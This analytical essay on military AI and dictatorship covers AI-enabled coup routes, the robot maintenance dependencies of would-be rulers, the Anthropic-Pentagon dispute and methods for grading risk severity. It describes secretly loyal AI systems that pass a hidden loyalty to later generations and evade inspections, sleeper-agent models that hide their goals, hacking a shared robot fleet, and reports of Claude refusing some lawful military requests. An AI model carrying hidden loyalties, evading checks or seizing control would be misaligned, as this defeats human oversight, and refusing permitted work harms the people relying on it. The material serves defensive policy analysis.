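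By late November, the most notable result was a spoken understanding about military AI. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi was more general in public, saying that AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

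According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had already affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, but its scope depends on the meaning of "major". An army could order an operation and still let its drones choose their own targets. The rule also wouldn't stop a preventive war, because people would decide to start it.

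The incident channel could be more useful. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, Washington could say so before Beijing mistook it for sabotage. On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the talks planned for November took place.

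Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Rendall and colleagues had cited earlier, looser chip rules as evidence that Washington was not consistently racing, and the new restrictions weaken that argument. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

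## Whether robots could keep a ruler in power without human support

When a ruler only wants to control his own country, the people best placed to stop him usually work for him, and foreign missiles pose little threat. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall, and workers can shut down railways and power stations. How much a dictator would gain from robots depends on how often such people have stopped a ruler, and on whether machines could do their jobs.

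### Leipzig and Moscow

On Monday evenings in the autumn of 1989, people in Leipzig, then in communist East Germany, marched after prayers for peace in the city's churches. The government wanted to end the marches on 9 October and openly threatened to use firearms, according to *October 9, 1989*, an account by Leipzig's Museum in der Runden Ecke. Chinese troops had killed hundreds of people, and perhaps many more, in Beijing that June, so people in Leipzig feared a massacre. Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* describes hospitals clearing whole wards and preparing extra blood.

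About 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting, and at least 70,000 people marched. The police chief suggested a retreat, according to the Museum in der Runden Ecke. The party leader, Erich Honecker, was not available in Berlin, and the local leaders pulled the forces back. Egon Krenz, who replaced Honecker nine days later, later claimed to have given the order not to intervene. The Berlin Wall fell exactly a month after the march.

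The crowd outnumbered the security forces by about nine to one, but the security forces had the guns. Stopping the march would have required someone to order a massacre and thousands of people to help carry it out. Armed robots would have removed the need for those thousands. The local leaders would still have had to give the order, unless the robots took orders directly from Berlin.

On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials declared a state of emergency and held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so on paper they commanded nearly all the armed men in the country. They ordered tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, who had won Russia's presidential election two months earlier, climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and denounced the coup. Tens of thousands of people gathered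 to protect the building, and one officer moved some of his tanks to defend it.

The plotters wanted Alpha, a KGB commando unit, to lead an attack on the parliament on the night of 20 August. Its officers expected a bloodbath and refused. Senior commanders in the air force and the airborne troops also refused or stalled. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles. The next day the defence minister withdrew his troops, and the coup collapsed.

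The plotters had plenty of soldiers in Moscow but lacked a few hundred willing to storm one building. Machines able to do that job might have changed the result. But robots would not have helped with the plotters' own hesitation. On the first morning, commandos had surrounded Yeltsin's country house, and nobody ordered them to arrest him.

### How often refusal works

Both cases ended well for the crowds, which makes them a biased sample. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. When governments cracked down, nonviolent campaigns were six times as likely to succeed as violent ones.

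Defections are part of their explanation, because soldiers are more likely to disobey an order to shoot unarmed people than one to shoot people who are shooting at them. If so, machines that fire on either kind of crowd would remove one of the main advantages of peaceful protest. We can't tell from the percentages how large that effect would be, since people may choose peaceful methods where a government is already weak, and soldiers may change sides because they expect the ruler to fall anyway.

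Nearly half of the nonviolent campaigns did not fully succeed, and a ruler can stay in power even if some soldiers refuse orders. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the demonstrators. His superiors replaced him, a court later sent him to prison, and other units cleared the streets. Robots would therefore matter most to a ruler who can't find enough willing soldiers, as in Leipzig and Moscow, and would add little for one who can.

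### Three routes to a coup with few human helpers

A ruler may acquire obedient machines legally, or a small group may use them to take power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could let a very small group, or even one person, stage a coup. All three require AI far more capable than any that existed at the time of writing. The AI would have to outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and control robots that can fully replace soldiers.

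**Open loyalty to the leader.** Forethought imagines a country that fears a rival and hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first if the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some situations. A president could notice this opportunity for a coup years after the army buys the robots, even if nobody was planning one at the time.

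Today's military AI only follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. An army that kept this design but removed the operators would lose the people who could refuse orders. The most doubtful step toward such an army is the purchase, because generals would be buying machines that made them less necessary. They might still agree if they expected to lose a war otherwise.

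**Secret loyalty to a developer.** In this scenario, the chief executive of an AI company replaces his engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes this loyalty on to the one it builds. Eventually these systems design or control military robots, which pass the army's tests and wait for his order.

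Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them. But Forethought concedes that such deception is still basic and easy to discover. Adding it to a major AI system would take a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice. The route therefore depends on AI doing most AI research by itself.

The plotter would have to fool every inspection. If inspectors check five generations of the AI, and each check has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding the hidden loyalty, the loyalty escapes all five with a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The checks may not be independent, because a secretly loyal system could help its successors pass. Inspectors might also have much weaker AI than the company, or no access to its training data.

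**Exclusive access to powerful AI.** A small group could also use AI that nobody else has. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading AI projects, and faster AI research to widen the leading project's advantage. A government might merge the remaining projects for security reasons. Within a project, managers would probably restrict the most dangerous abilities to a few people, and automation would replace researchers who now need access for their work.

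Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, add that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies developing them. A company could use such systems to improve its AI for months before the public saw them. They warn that this might let a company accumulate power without outsiders detecting it.

The group could use its AI to hack robots that the army already owns. This would be easier if most of the robots shared the same software, because a few flaws might expose nearly all of them. The group could instead secretly build its own robot army, but that seems harder because factories need land, materials and electricity, all of which leave traces. A company that already used robots to make ordinary goods would have a better chance of hiding a switch to making military robots.

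### Why control of part of the forces may be enough

Robots could help in a coup even if the army were only partly automated. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Officers outside the plot often wait to see who will win, because joining the losing side can get them killed.

In a hypothetical example, ten commanders all oppose a coup. One would resist alone, another would resist if one colleague already had, a third would need two colleagues, and so on. If they can see what the others do, the first commander's resistance leads the second to join, then the third, until all ten resist. If the plotters arrest the first commander before he acts, nobody resists, although the other nine still oppose the coup and have their troops. Yeltsin's speech from the tank worked against the Moscow plotters partly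 because it gave hesitant officers an early example.

A small robot force could seize the capital's broadcasters and command centres and arrest the officers most likely to resist. The robots would not defect the way some of the tank crews did in Moscow. Plotters could also use AI to deceive the rest of the army. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it and use it to tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

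Soldiers often hesitate to oppose a coup because they don't want to shoot fellow soldiers, but they would have much less reason to spare robots. An attack by machines would also show that the plotters had few human supporters, which might encourage resistance. A small automated force is therefore most dangerous when it can seize power before other units know what is happening.

### Keeping power after taking it

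Plotters may need obedience in only a few buildings for a few hours to seize power, but a ruler who wants to keep it needs people or machines that will find and arrest opponents, guard prisons and run the economy, every day and across the whole country. An assessor should estimate the two risks separately, because machines that could storm a parliament may be useless for running a police station.

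Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* how a government's dependence on its security forces limits what it can do to its people. It can't do too much harm to those forces, or to the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or let others do so. Individual officers and whole organisations can also refuse particular orders. Automating the security forces would weaken both limits.

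This could happen without a coup. An elected government might automate one service after another for good reasons, such as reducing costs, corruption and crime. Elections could continue, but politicians would need public consent less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on taxpayers. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, citizens might lose influence in the same way.

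Rulers also depend on their security forces. The Shah of Iran had huge oil revenues and a large, well-equipped army. Strikes by oil workers cut off much of the money in late 1978, and his government fell in February 1979, within hours of the army declaring itself neutral. To survive a similar revolt, a ruler would need machines that could replace both the oil workers and the soldiers.

#### Surveillance and enforcement

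Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before protesters could put real pressure on the government. Police can detain a few dozen organisers a month before a protest much more easily than they can arrest a crowd of 70,000. AI reduces the labour this takes, because software can read messages and compare faces in place of thousands of human watchers. It could also help a government to prosecute its opponents selectively for minor offences that officials now lack the time to pursue.

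East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million, and they knew about the Monday marches. Better information wouldn't necessarily have saved the government, because in Leipzig it lacked people who would use force against so many others. Surveillance helps a ruler most when it keeps a protest small enough for the police he trusts to control.

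Robots would have to deal with the remaining protests, which takes much more than shooting. Police officers search flats, climb stairs, restrain struggling prisoners and decide who started a fight. A drone can kill a demonstrator, but it can't do most of these things. Some arrests might be unnecessary if people obeyed because they feared a drone would kill them. But a ruler who relied on killing alone would still struggle to run an economy that needed skilled workers.

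#### Succession

As a dictator ages, his supporters start to look for a successor. Naming an heir gives them someone to gather around, but leaving the succession open invites a fight after his death. Robots that obeyed only him would have no commander once he died. If he programmed them to obey his heir next, the heir would gain from killing him.

Forethought suggests that coup leaders could avoid the problem of succession by using AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future. Human heirs often ignore a ruler's plans. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos to preserve his dictatorship in Spain, but after Franco died in 1975 the new king helped to dismantle it, and Spain had a democratic constitution by 1978. If an AI system kept following a dead ruler's instructions, a dictatorship could not end this way. The probability of lasting totalitarianism also depends on whether the system could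 interpret those instructions sensibly in circumstances the ruler had never imagined.

### What AI already does in repression

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced how governments developed and used six AI systems:

- Flock Safety's number-plate readers in the United States
- police vans with live facial recognition in Britain
- SlimmeCheck, a Dutch system for checking welfare applications
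- Lavender, Israel's targeting program
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a Chinese police system used in Xinjiang
- Sfera, a Russian facial-recognition system

The researchers found the same features supporting authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected the features to differ significantly. Governments gave police access to data that other agencies had collected, and regulators left gaps in the rules. Some systems recorded traits that identify vulnerable groups. Users also ignored procedures meant to keep people in control, so there was little human oversight in practice.

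In all six cases, software finds or rates people and human officials act on the result. The Chinese platform, for example, flags people as suspicious, and police officers question or detain them. This is good evidence that machines can replace many of the watchers, but not that they can replace the people who make arrests. Because Sania and colleagues could choose only systems with enough public information in English, the six cases can't show how common such systems are, and the most secret ones may be worse.

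As of late 2026, no government is publicly known to have used robots to stay in power after its soldiers and police refused to obey. It would be hard to try, because no available robot can do an officer's whole job. AI currently helps rulers use their human police more effectively.

### Whether technicians would become the new kingmakers

Robots need repairs, electricity, spare parts and software updates. If people provide these, a ruler who replaced his police with robots might just depend on a different group of people who could refuse to cooperate.

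Suppose a country of ten million people has 30,000 police officers, each working 40 hours a week. A robot that spent 48 of the week's 168 hours charging or under repair would be available for 120, so 10,000 robots could cover the same hours. If each technician could look after ten robots, the ruler would need 1,000 technicians. This generously assumes that a robot is as useful as an officer. Even so, he would depend on people, though far fewer, and he could pay them more and watch them much more closely.

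Technicians would also take longer to stop a ruler than the Leipzig police, who stopped a crackdown in one evening. If 2 per cent of the working robots broke down each day and nobody repaired them, 87 per cent would still work after a week, 55 per cent after a month and 16 per cent after three months. A strike by technicians might eventually bring the ruler down, but he would have weeks to arrest the strikers or hire others.

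Losing electricity or software could stop a robot army much faster than losing its mechanics. Batteries last hours or days, so power-station workers could stop the robots quickly unless the ruler had his own generators. Someone with access to the control software might disable every robot at once. Programmers and network engineers would therefore be more likely than mechanics to decide who rules.

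For most countries, some of these people would be foreigners. On 27 November 2026, Poland signed a five-year contract for Maven, battlefield software from the American company Palantir. Its defence minister said that Poland would keep the servers, the data and "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* objects that this doesn't settle who writes and updates the software. A small dictatorship that bought a robot police force would have the same problem. Its ruler could choose a supplier that didn't care how citizens were treated, but would then depend on that supplier's government.

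The best reply is that AI could do the technical work as well. Forethought considers AI that can do physical as well as mental labour, in which case robots could repair robots and run the factories that make their parts. This reply is logically sound but requires much more automation. Anyone making a claim about robotic control should therefore specify who maintains the machines. If the claim assumes that machines do, it can't be more probable than a largely automated industrial economy by the same date.

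### Hacked, disobedient and impossible to threaten

If a ruler replaced 30,000 police officers with robots running the same software, one flaw could let a hacker disable or take over the whole force, whereas bribing thousands of officers would take time and risk discovery. The ruler could buy from several suppliers, but he would then have to trust more people. Disconnecting the robots from outside networks would make them harder to hack but also harder to coordinate. The threat of hacking would make his rule less secure, but a successful hack might just put another small group in control of the robots.

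Misaligned machines, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, could also fail a ruler. If they disobeyed openly, he would probably not use them. Forethought is more concerned about systems that hide their goals. A coup that relied on such systems might succeed until they took power themselves. An assessor should count that possibility against the ruler's chances of staying in power, but it is no reason for the people he rules to feel safer.

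An autocrat may also distrust a force he can't frighten. Rulers control generals with money, promotion and the threat of prison or worse. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that sanctions don't work on autonomous AI, and that authoritarian states are as exposed to this loss of control as democracies. The argument is about law, but it also applies to a dictator's threats.

The reply is that a ruler needs to threaten only subordinates who have ambitions of their own. He could test his robots with false orders to betray him, use some systems to monitor others, and threaten the people who build them. But a robot with a secret loyalty would pass the tests. A suspicious ruler would probably keep some human guards to watch the machines, so he would still need the guards' consent.

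A ruler would have to compare this risk with the risk of relying on people. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, in which military or other elites used or threatened force. A ruler who expects his generals to turn on him might accept machines that he only partly trusts.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US defence department and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, fought over whether a supplier may limit how a military uses its AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Anthropic relaxed many of its rules for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

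Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept such a term, and it refused on the 26th. On 3 March he determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The risk label also prevents defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

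Hegseth had acted under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, permanently blocked one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law behind that designation is broader and doesn't require a hostile motive.

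Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed several rulings that favoured the government since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had announced no decision by early December, so the second designation still stood.

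In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic said it objected to autonomous weapons because current AI isn't reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. The dispute wasn't about a coup, but the Pentagon's argument bears directly on whether robot armies would obey. PJ Media's opinion piece *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments and intercepted messages about violence. Officials argued that commanders couldn't be certain Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it.

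That is a reasonable military concern, since a soldier's life may depend on the answer. But a machine that never refuses lacks the independence that Alpha's officers showed in Moscow. According to Anthropic's petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". If that reading stands, a government might be able to exclude a supplier whose robots refused to help with a coup by arguing that they might also refuse a lawful order.

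There is also a good argument against leaving such limits to companies. A chief executive who can decide what an army may do has power that voters didn't give him, and the secret loyalties route that Forethought describes starts with someone in that position. Lin found that Anthropic had no hidden access to the models it had supplied for national security systems, but another company might have such access. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported Anthropic in court, but Matthew Guariglia, one of its policy analysts, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Congress should protect people from mass surveillance so that their privacy doesn't depend on private contract talks.

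Even Lin agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. A company's refusal can therefore delay a government or make its plans public, but it can't stop a government that finds a more willing company.

### Safeguards that answer a mechanism

Forethought recommends that armies develop military AI with systems from several independent projects, to stop a secret loyalty in one developer's systems from spreading through the whole force. How well this works depends on how much of the force a coup requires.

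Suppose each robot supplier independently has a 5 per cent chance of having a secret loyalty. If one supplier provides all the robots, the chance that a disloyal supplier controls enough of them for a coup is 5 per cent. If three suppliers each provide a third and a coup needs two-thirds of the robots, at least two suppliers must be disloyal, and the chance falls to about 0.7 per cent. This assumes that disloyal suppliers would cooperate with one another, which may be too pessimistic. But if one-third of the robots is enough, any disloyal supplier could attempt a coup, and the chance that at least one is disloyal is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. Adding suppliers would then increase the danger, so the army would also need to make sure that the other two-thirds of the robots could intervene quickly.

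The safeguard against robots that are openly loyal to a leader is to build them to follow the law even when he orders otherwise, but it can be hard to decide what the law requires. During a constitutional crisis, a president and a parliament may both claim to be acting legally, and a robot might not have the information to judge. Designers could program robots to do nothing in such cases. This would prevent them from helping a coup, but also from resisting one, and an enemy might try to create the same confusion during a war to stop them from acting. Law-abiding robots are also no safeguard where a dictator writes the laws.

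Limiting who can command the robots avoids some of these problems because the robots don't have to interpret a constitution. Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers, or several senior officials could have to approve the largest operations, perhaps with a veto for judges. A president could gradually appoint loyal people to all these posts, but he would still need their consent, as rulers do now. These checks would slow decisions, and commanders would press for exceptions in a war.

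None of this directly addresses the risk of a small group having AI that nobody else has. For that, Forethought wants companies to disclose what their systems can do and to share access with auditors and several branches of government. It also wants governments to use the best hacking AI to find and repair flaws in military systems before deploying robots widely. However, anyone given access to dangerous abilities could leak or misuse them.

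A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards. Forethought still expects them to help, because many people who would seize power if given the chance would not spend years working to create that chance. This is plausible for a president who discovers during a crisis that the army's robots obey him alone, but less convincing for a ruler who is already dismantling courts and elections. Forethought also designed its safeguards for democracies, so citizens of a dictatorship would have to rely more on foreign suppliers, export restrictions and the ruler's own technicians.

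## Grading how bad each outcome would be

Safeguards against a robotic dictatorship would require time and money from armies, and how much it is reasonable to spend depends partly on how bad the dictatorship would be. Garcia (2026) points out in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* that military AI has no universally accepted risk framework. An assessor therefore has to choose measures of severity and explain them.

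The death count should include people who die later from hunger or disease that the event caused. "People affected" needs a definition too, such as everyone who loses the freedom to criticise the government. Duration is how long the harm lasts, which may be much longer than the attack. To grade reversibility, the assessor should name who could end or repair the harm and how.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) grades outcomes by magnitude, timing and "systemic depth", which combines how long a harm lasts with how easily people can remedy it. It is better to grade these last two separately, because a dictatorship might last forty years even though a neighbouring army could have ended it in a month.

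| Outcome | Deaths | People affected | Duration | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm attack on a city | Fewer than ten to several thousand | The city's residents | Hours, then years of fear and injury | The city can recover |
| Preventive war between nuclear powers | Thousands to billions | Most of the world | Days to years of fighting, decades of damage | Slow and partial |
| Coercive dominance by one state | Possibly none | Most people outside that state | Years, or far longer if rivals can't rearm | Rivals might catch up |
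| Robotic dictatorship in one country | None to a large share of the population | Millions to 1.4 billion | Decades, perhaps longer | Other states could intervene or cut off supplies |
| Worldwide robotic dictatorship | None to many millions or more | Everyone, including people born later | Unknown | No outside state could help |

These are rough judgements, and some of the ranges are very wide. A nuclear war could stop after a few explosions at sea. At the other extreme, researchers led by Lili Xia estimated in 2022 that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. That estimate depends on how much soot from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere, and other scientists dispute the amount.

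Dictatorships also vary in how many people they kill. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. A ruler with robots might kill hardly anyone because nobody would dare to resist. But if he no longer needed people to work or fight for him, he would have less reason to keep them alive.

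### How many people a swarm could kill

For drones that each attack one person, as in *Slaughterbots*, the estimate is:

Deaths = number launched × share that arrive × share of arrivals that kill

For drones with larger warheads, the last number would be the average deaths per arrival and could be more than one.

Evidence is mixed on what share of attacking drones reach their targets. In January 2018, Syrian rebels sent 13 home-made drones against two Russian bases. Russia said it stopped them all, while the rebels said they destroyed an expensive missile launcher. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, could not confirm the rebels' claim. He also cites a model in which eight drones attack an American destroyer and four probably hit it, although jamming could reduce that number considerably.

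On a larger scale, Russia launched about 800 drones and decoys at Ukraine on one night in September 2025. Ukraine said it stopped nearly 750, so about 7 per cent got through. Fewer than ten people died, but most of these drones were not aimed at individuals, so the death toll is a poor guide to how many people a swarm designed to target individuals would kill.

| | Launched | Share that arrive | Share of arrivals that kill | Deaths |
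|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low inputs | 1,000 | 7% | 10% | 7 |
| High inputs | 10,000 | 50% | 80% | 4,000 |

The high estimate combines the destroyer model's result with the 80 per cent reliability that Russell thought good enough for an army. The number of drones accounts for only a factor of ten of the difference. With the low shares, even 10,000 drones would kill only about 70 people.

The arms dealer in *Slaughterbots* claims that $25 million worth of drones can wipe out half a city. In a city of a million people, that means 500,000 deaths. With the high shares, the attack would require 1.25 million drones, so each could cost at most $20. With the low shares, it would require about 71 million drones, so each could cost at most about 35 cents.

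The inputs can also affect one another. More drones may exhaust the defenders' ammunition, which raises the share that arrive. But people will run indoors after the first explosions, which lowers the share that kill. Ten times as many drones could therefore cause more or less than ten times as many deaths.

### Whether swarms are weapons of mass destruction

Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, argues that armed swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction if they move and choose targets by themselves. The American government alone has used 20 definitions of the term. Instead of picking one, he asks why people treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a separate class.

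One reason is the amount of harm. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn argues that a swarm can grow large enough to pass any casualty threshold, whether 1,000, 2,000 or some other number. He notes that Intel flew 2,018 drones together in 2018. Light shows have since used more than 10,000, though those drones fly planned routes and don't come under fire.

Another reason is moral. A gas cloud kills whoever is in its way, and Kallenborn thinks autonomous swarms will also be indiscriminate for now, because they can't reliably tell a rifle from a rake or a soldier from an armed farmer. He concedes that swarms lack a third feature of the class, which is killing by unusual means, such as disease or radiation.

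The argument about numbers also applies to handguns. Enough of them could kill 2,000 people, yet Kallenborn rejects a UN definition of weapons of mass destruction partly because it would include them. Russell gives the best answer, which is that each handgun needs a person to operate it and an autonomous drone doesn't. But drones still have to be manufactured, and Kallenborn acknowledges in *Swarming Drones* that swarms require a strong industrial base. The argument therefore depends on a forecast that someone will build huge numbers of drones. In a reply to Russell and his co-authors, excerpted by CNAS (2018), Scharre says that people who agree about the technology can still disagree about how institutions will react to it.

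Another objection is that defences against drones already exist. Researchers at Bard College counted 537 products for stopping aerial drones, whereas almost nothing protects a city from a nuclear explosion. Kallenborn accepts that swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction and that nuclear weapons will probably remain the more reliable deterrent.

START's announcement of a talk by Kallenborn, *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, likens swarms to chemical weapons, biological weapons that don't spread from person to person, and possibly small nuclear weapons. The chemical comparison is the most convincing. Chemical weapons caused more than 1.3 million casualties in the First World War but killed about 90,000 people, and masks helped against some of the chemicals. The Hiroshima bomb alone killed at least 90,000 people. Even with the high shares, an attacker would need 225,000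 drones to kill that many people.

If engineers taught a swarm to distinguish people accurately, it would no longer be indiscriminate, so the moral test might exclude it from the class even though it would be more useful to a dictator. Kallenborn himself warns that a government could use swarms for genocide by programming them to recognise visible signs of ethnicity.

Calling swarms weapons of mass destruction might make governments more willing to intervene against their users. In a 2012 poll that Kallenborn cites, 17 per cent of Americans supported military involvement in Syria, but 63 per cent would support it if Syria used chemical weapons on its people. The table should still record how many people a particular swarm could kill, which does not depend on the label.

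### What a death threshold leaves out

Surveys about catastrophic risk often define a catastrophe by the number of deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, for example, asked about events that kill at least a tenth of humanity, or about 830 million people today, within five years. By that definition, neither the Second World War, which killed roughly 3 per cent of the world's population, nor the Khmer Rouge's killings would count.

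On a scale that counts only deaths, a dictatorship that killed nobody would score zero even if it ruled the world for ever. That mistake can distort the whole risk estimate. The Federation of American Scientists calculates risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, so a consequence score of zero makes the risk zero, however likely the dictatorship is.

Person-years under oppression measure what the death count misses. A robotic dictatorship that rules ten million people for 50 years causes 500 million of them. To compare this with deaths, an assessor has to decide how bad a year of oppression is relative to a lost year of life:

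Harm = people × years × weight

If a year of oppression is a tenth as bad as a lost year, the weight is 0.1 and the dictatorship causes harm equal to 50 million lost years. With high inputs, the swarm attack kills 4,000 people. If each would have lived another 40 years, they lose 160,000 years in total, which makes the dictatorship about 300 times as bad. However, a threshold of 1,000 deaths would include only the attack.

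The choice of weight can reverse a ranking. Suppose a nuclear war kills 830 million people who would each have lived another 40 years, losing about 33 billion years of life. Suppose also that a bloodless dictatorship over 8.3 billion people lasts a century, causing 830 billion person-years of oppression. With a weight of 0.1 on each year of oppression, the dictatorship is two and a half times as bad as the war. With a weight of 0.04 they are equally bad, and with 0.01 the war is four times as bad.

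Person-years also have a serious defect, because a small loss of freedom can add up to a larger total than any massacre if enough people suffer it. Many people would reject that conclusion, and measurement cannot settle how much weight to give lost freedom relative to deaths. It is therefore safer to report deaths and person-years separately, and to state the weight used whenever they are added together.

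### Whether permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction

Some philosophers rank a permanent dictatorship close to human extinction. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), puts extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of humanity's potential in the same category. Toby Ord does the same in *The Precipice* (2020), counting a terrible society from which people can never recover as one form of existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours says permanent totalitarianism would be as bad as extinction or even worse.

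The reasoning starts from how many people might live in the future. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, there could be 10¹⁶ more lives, or ten thousand trillion. Extinction would prevent all of these lives, and lock-in, a state of affairs that those living under it can no longer change, could spoil nearly all of them. In either case, the people alive when it began would suffer only a tiny part of the loss.

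Whether lock-in is worse than extinction depends on what life under it would be like. Someone who thinks most oppressed people still have lives worth living will rank extinction as worse.

Every such regime so far has either fallen or not yet lasted a century. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. War, resistance or trouble over succession ended the regimes that fell. This record is good evidence about dictatorships with foreign enemies and human soldiers, but weaker evidence about a worldwide regime enforced by machines, because there has never been one and machines might weaken the forces that ended earlier regimes.

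The record still matters because the comparison with extinction requires the regime to be permanent or nearly so. A thousand-year tyranny would be worse than anything in history, but it would last for only a millionth of a billion-year future. An assessor who writes "permanent" when the evidence supports only "longer than a human lifetime" greatly exaggerates the severity.

Critics also doubt that anyone can weigh the far future so confidently. A policy that reduced the chance of lock-in by one in a million would save, on average, ten billion of those 10¹⁶ lives, which is more than the number alive today. A policy that reduced it by one in a trillion would save 10,000. Nobody has evidence good enough to tell these two effects apart, so the answer depends on a guess about a tiny probability.

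The philosopher David Thorstad objects that the future may be much shorter than such calculations assume. If humanity had a 10 per cent chance of dying out in each century, it would survive about nine more centuries on average. A dictatorship that lasted the whole time would still be dreadful, but it would affect a tiny fraction of 10¹⁶ lives.

To use the table without settling this dispute, an assessor can first grade the harm over the next hundred years, then give a separate grade that includes the far future. Readers who distrust the second grade can still use the first.

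### Why a colour-coded matrix can rank risks wrongly

Governments and companies often show risks on a grid, with likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a colour in each cell. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that these grids can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

Suppose that in a risk matrix, a probability below 10 per cent is "low" and one from 10 to 50 per cent is "medium", while 1,000 to 100,000 deaths is "medium" severity. A risk of medium severity is green if its probability is low and amber if its probability is medium.

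| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Colour | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 1,100 | Amber | 121 |
| B | 9% | 90,000 | Green | 8,100 |

Expected deaths are the probability of an outcome multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause. Risk B has about 67 times as many expected deaths as Risk A, but an official who deals with amber risks first will deal with A before B. This happens because the matrix puts 9 and 11 per cent in different probability bands but puts 1,100 and 90,000 deaths in the same severity band.

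Narrower bands would make such errors smaller but not remove them. Cox found that matrices can do worse than random choice when more severe risks are less likely. This pattern is common with AI-powered weapons, since small attacks are much more likely than a world war. The top band also has no upper limit, so a war that kills 200,000 people and one that kills five billion may both appear as "catastrophic".

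A matrix is still a quick way to show a committee which risks someone has considered. But its colours hide the numbers in the rough bands, even if those bands may look more honest than precise numbers that nobody can defend. If a committee insists on a matrix, the assessor can print the range of probabilities and the four severity grades beside each risk so that readers can check the ranking.

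## Estimating likelihood from history and from chains of steps

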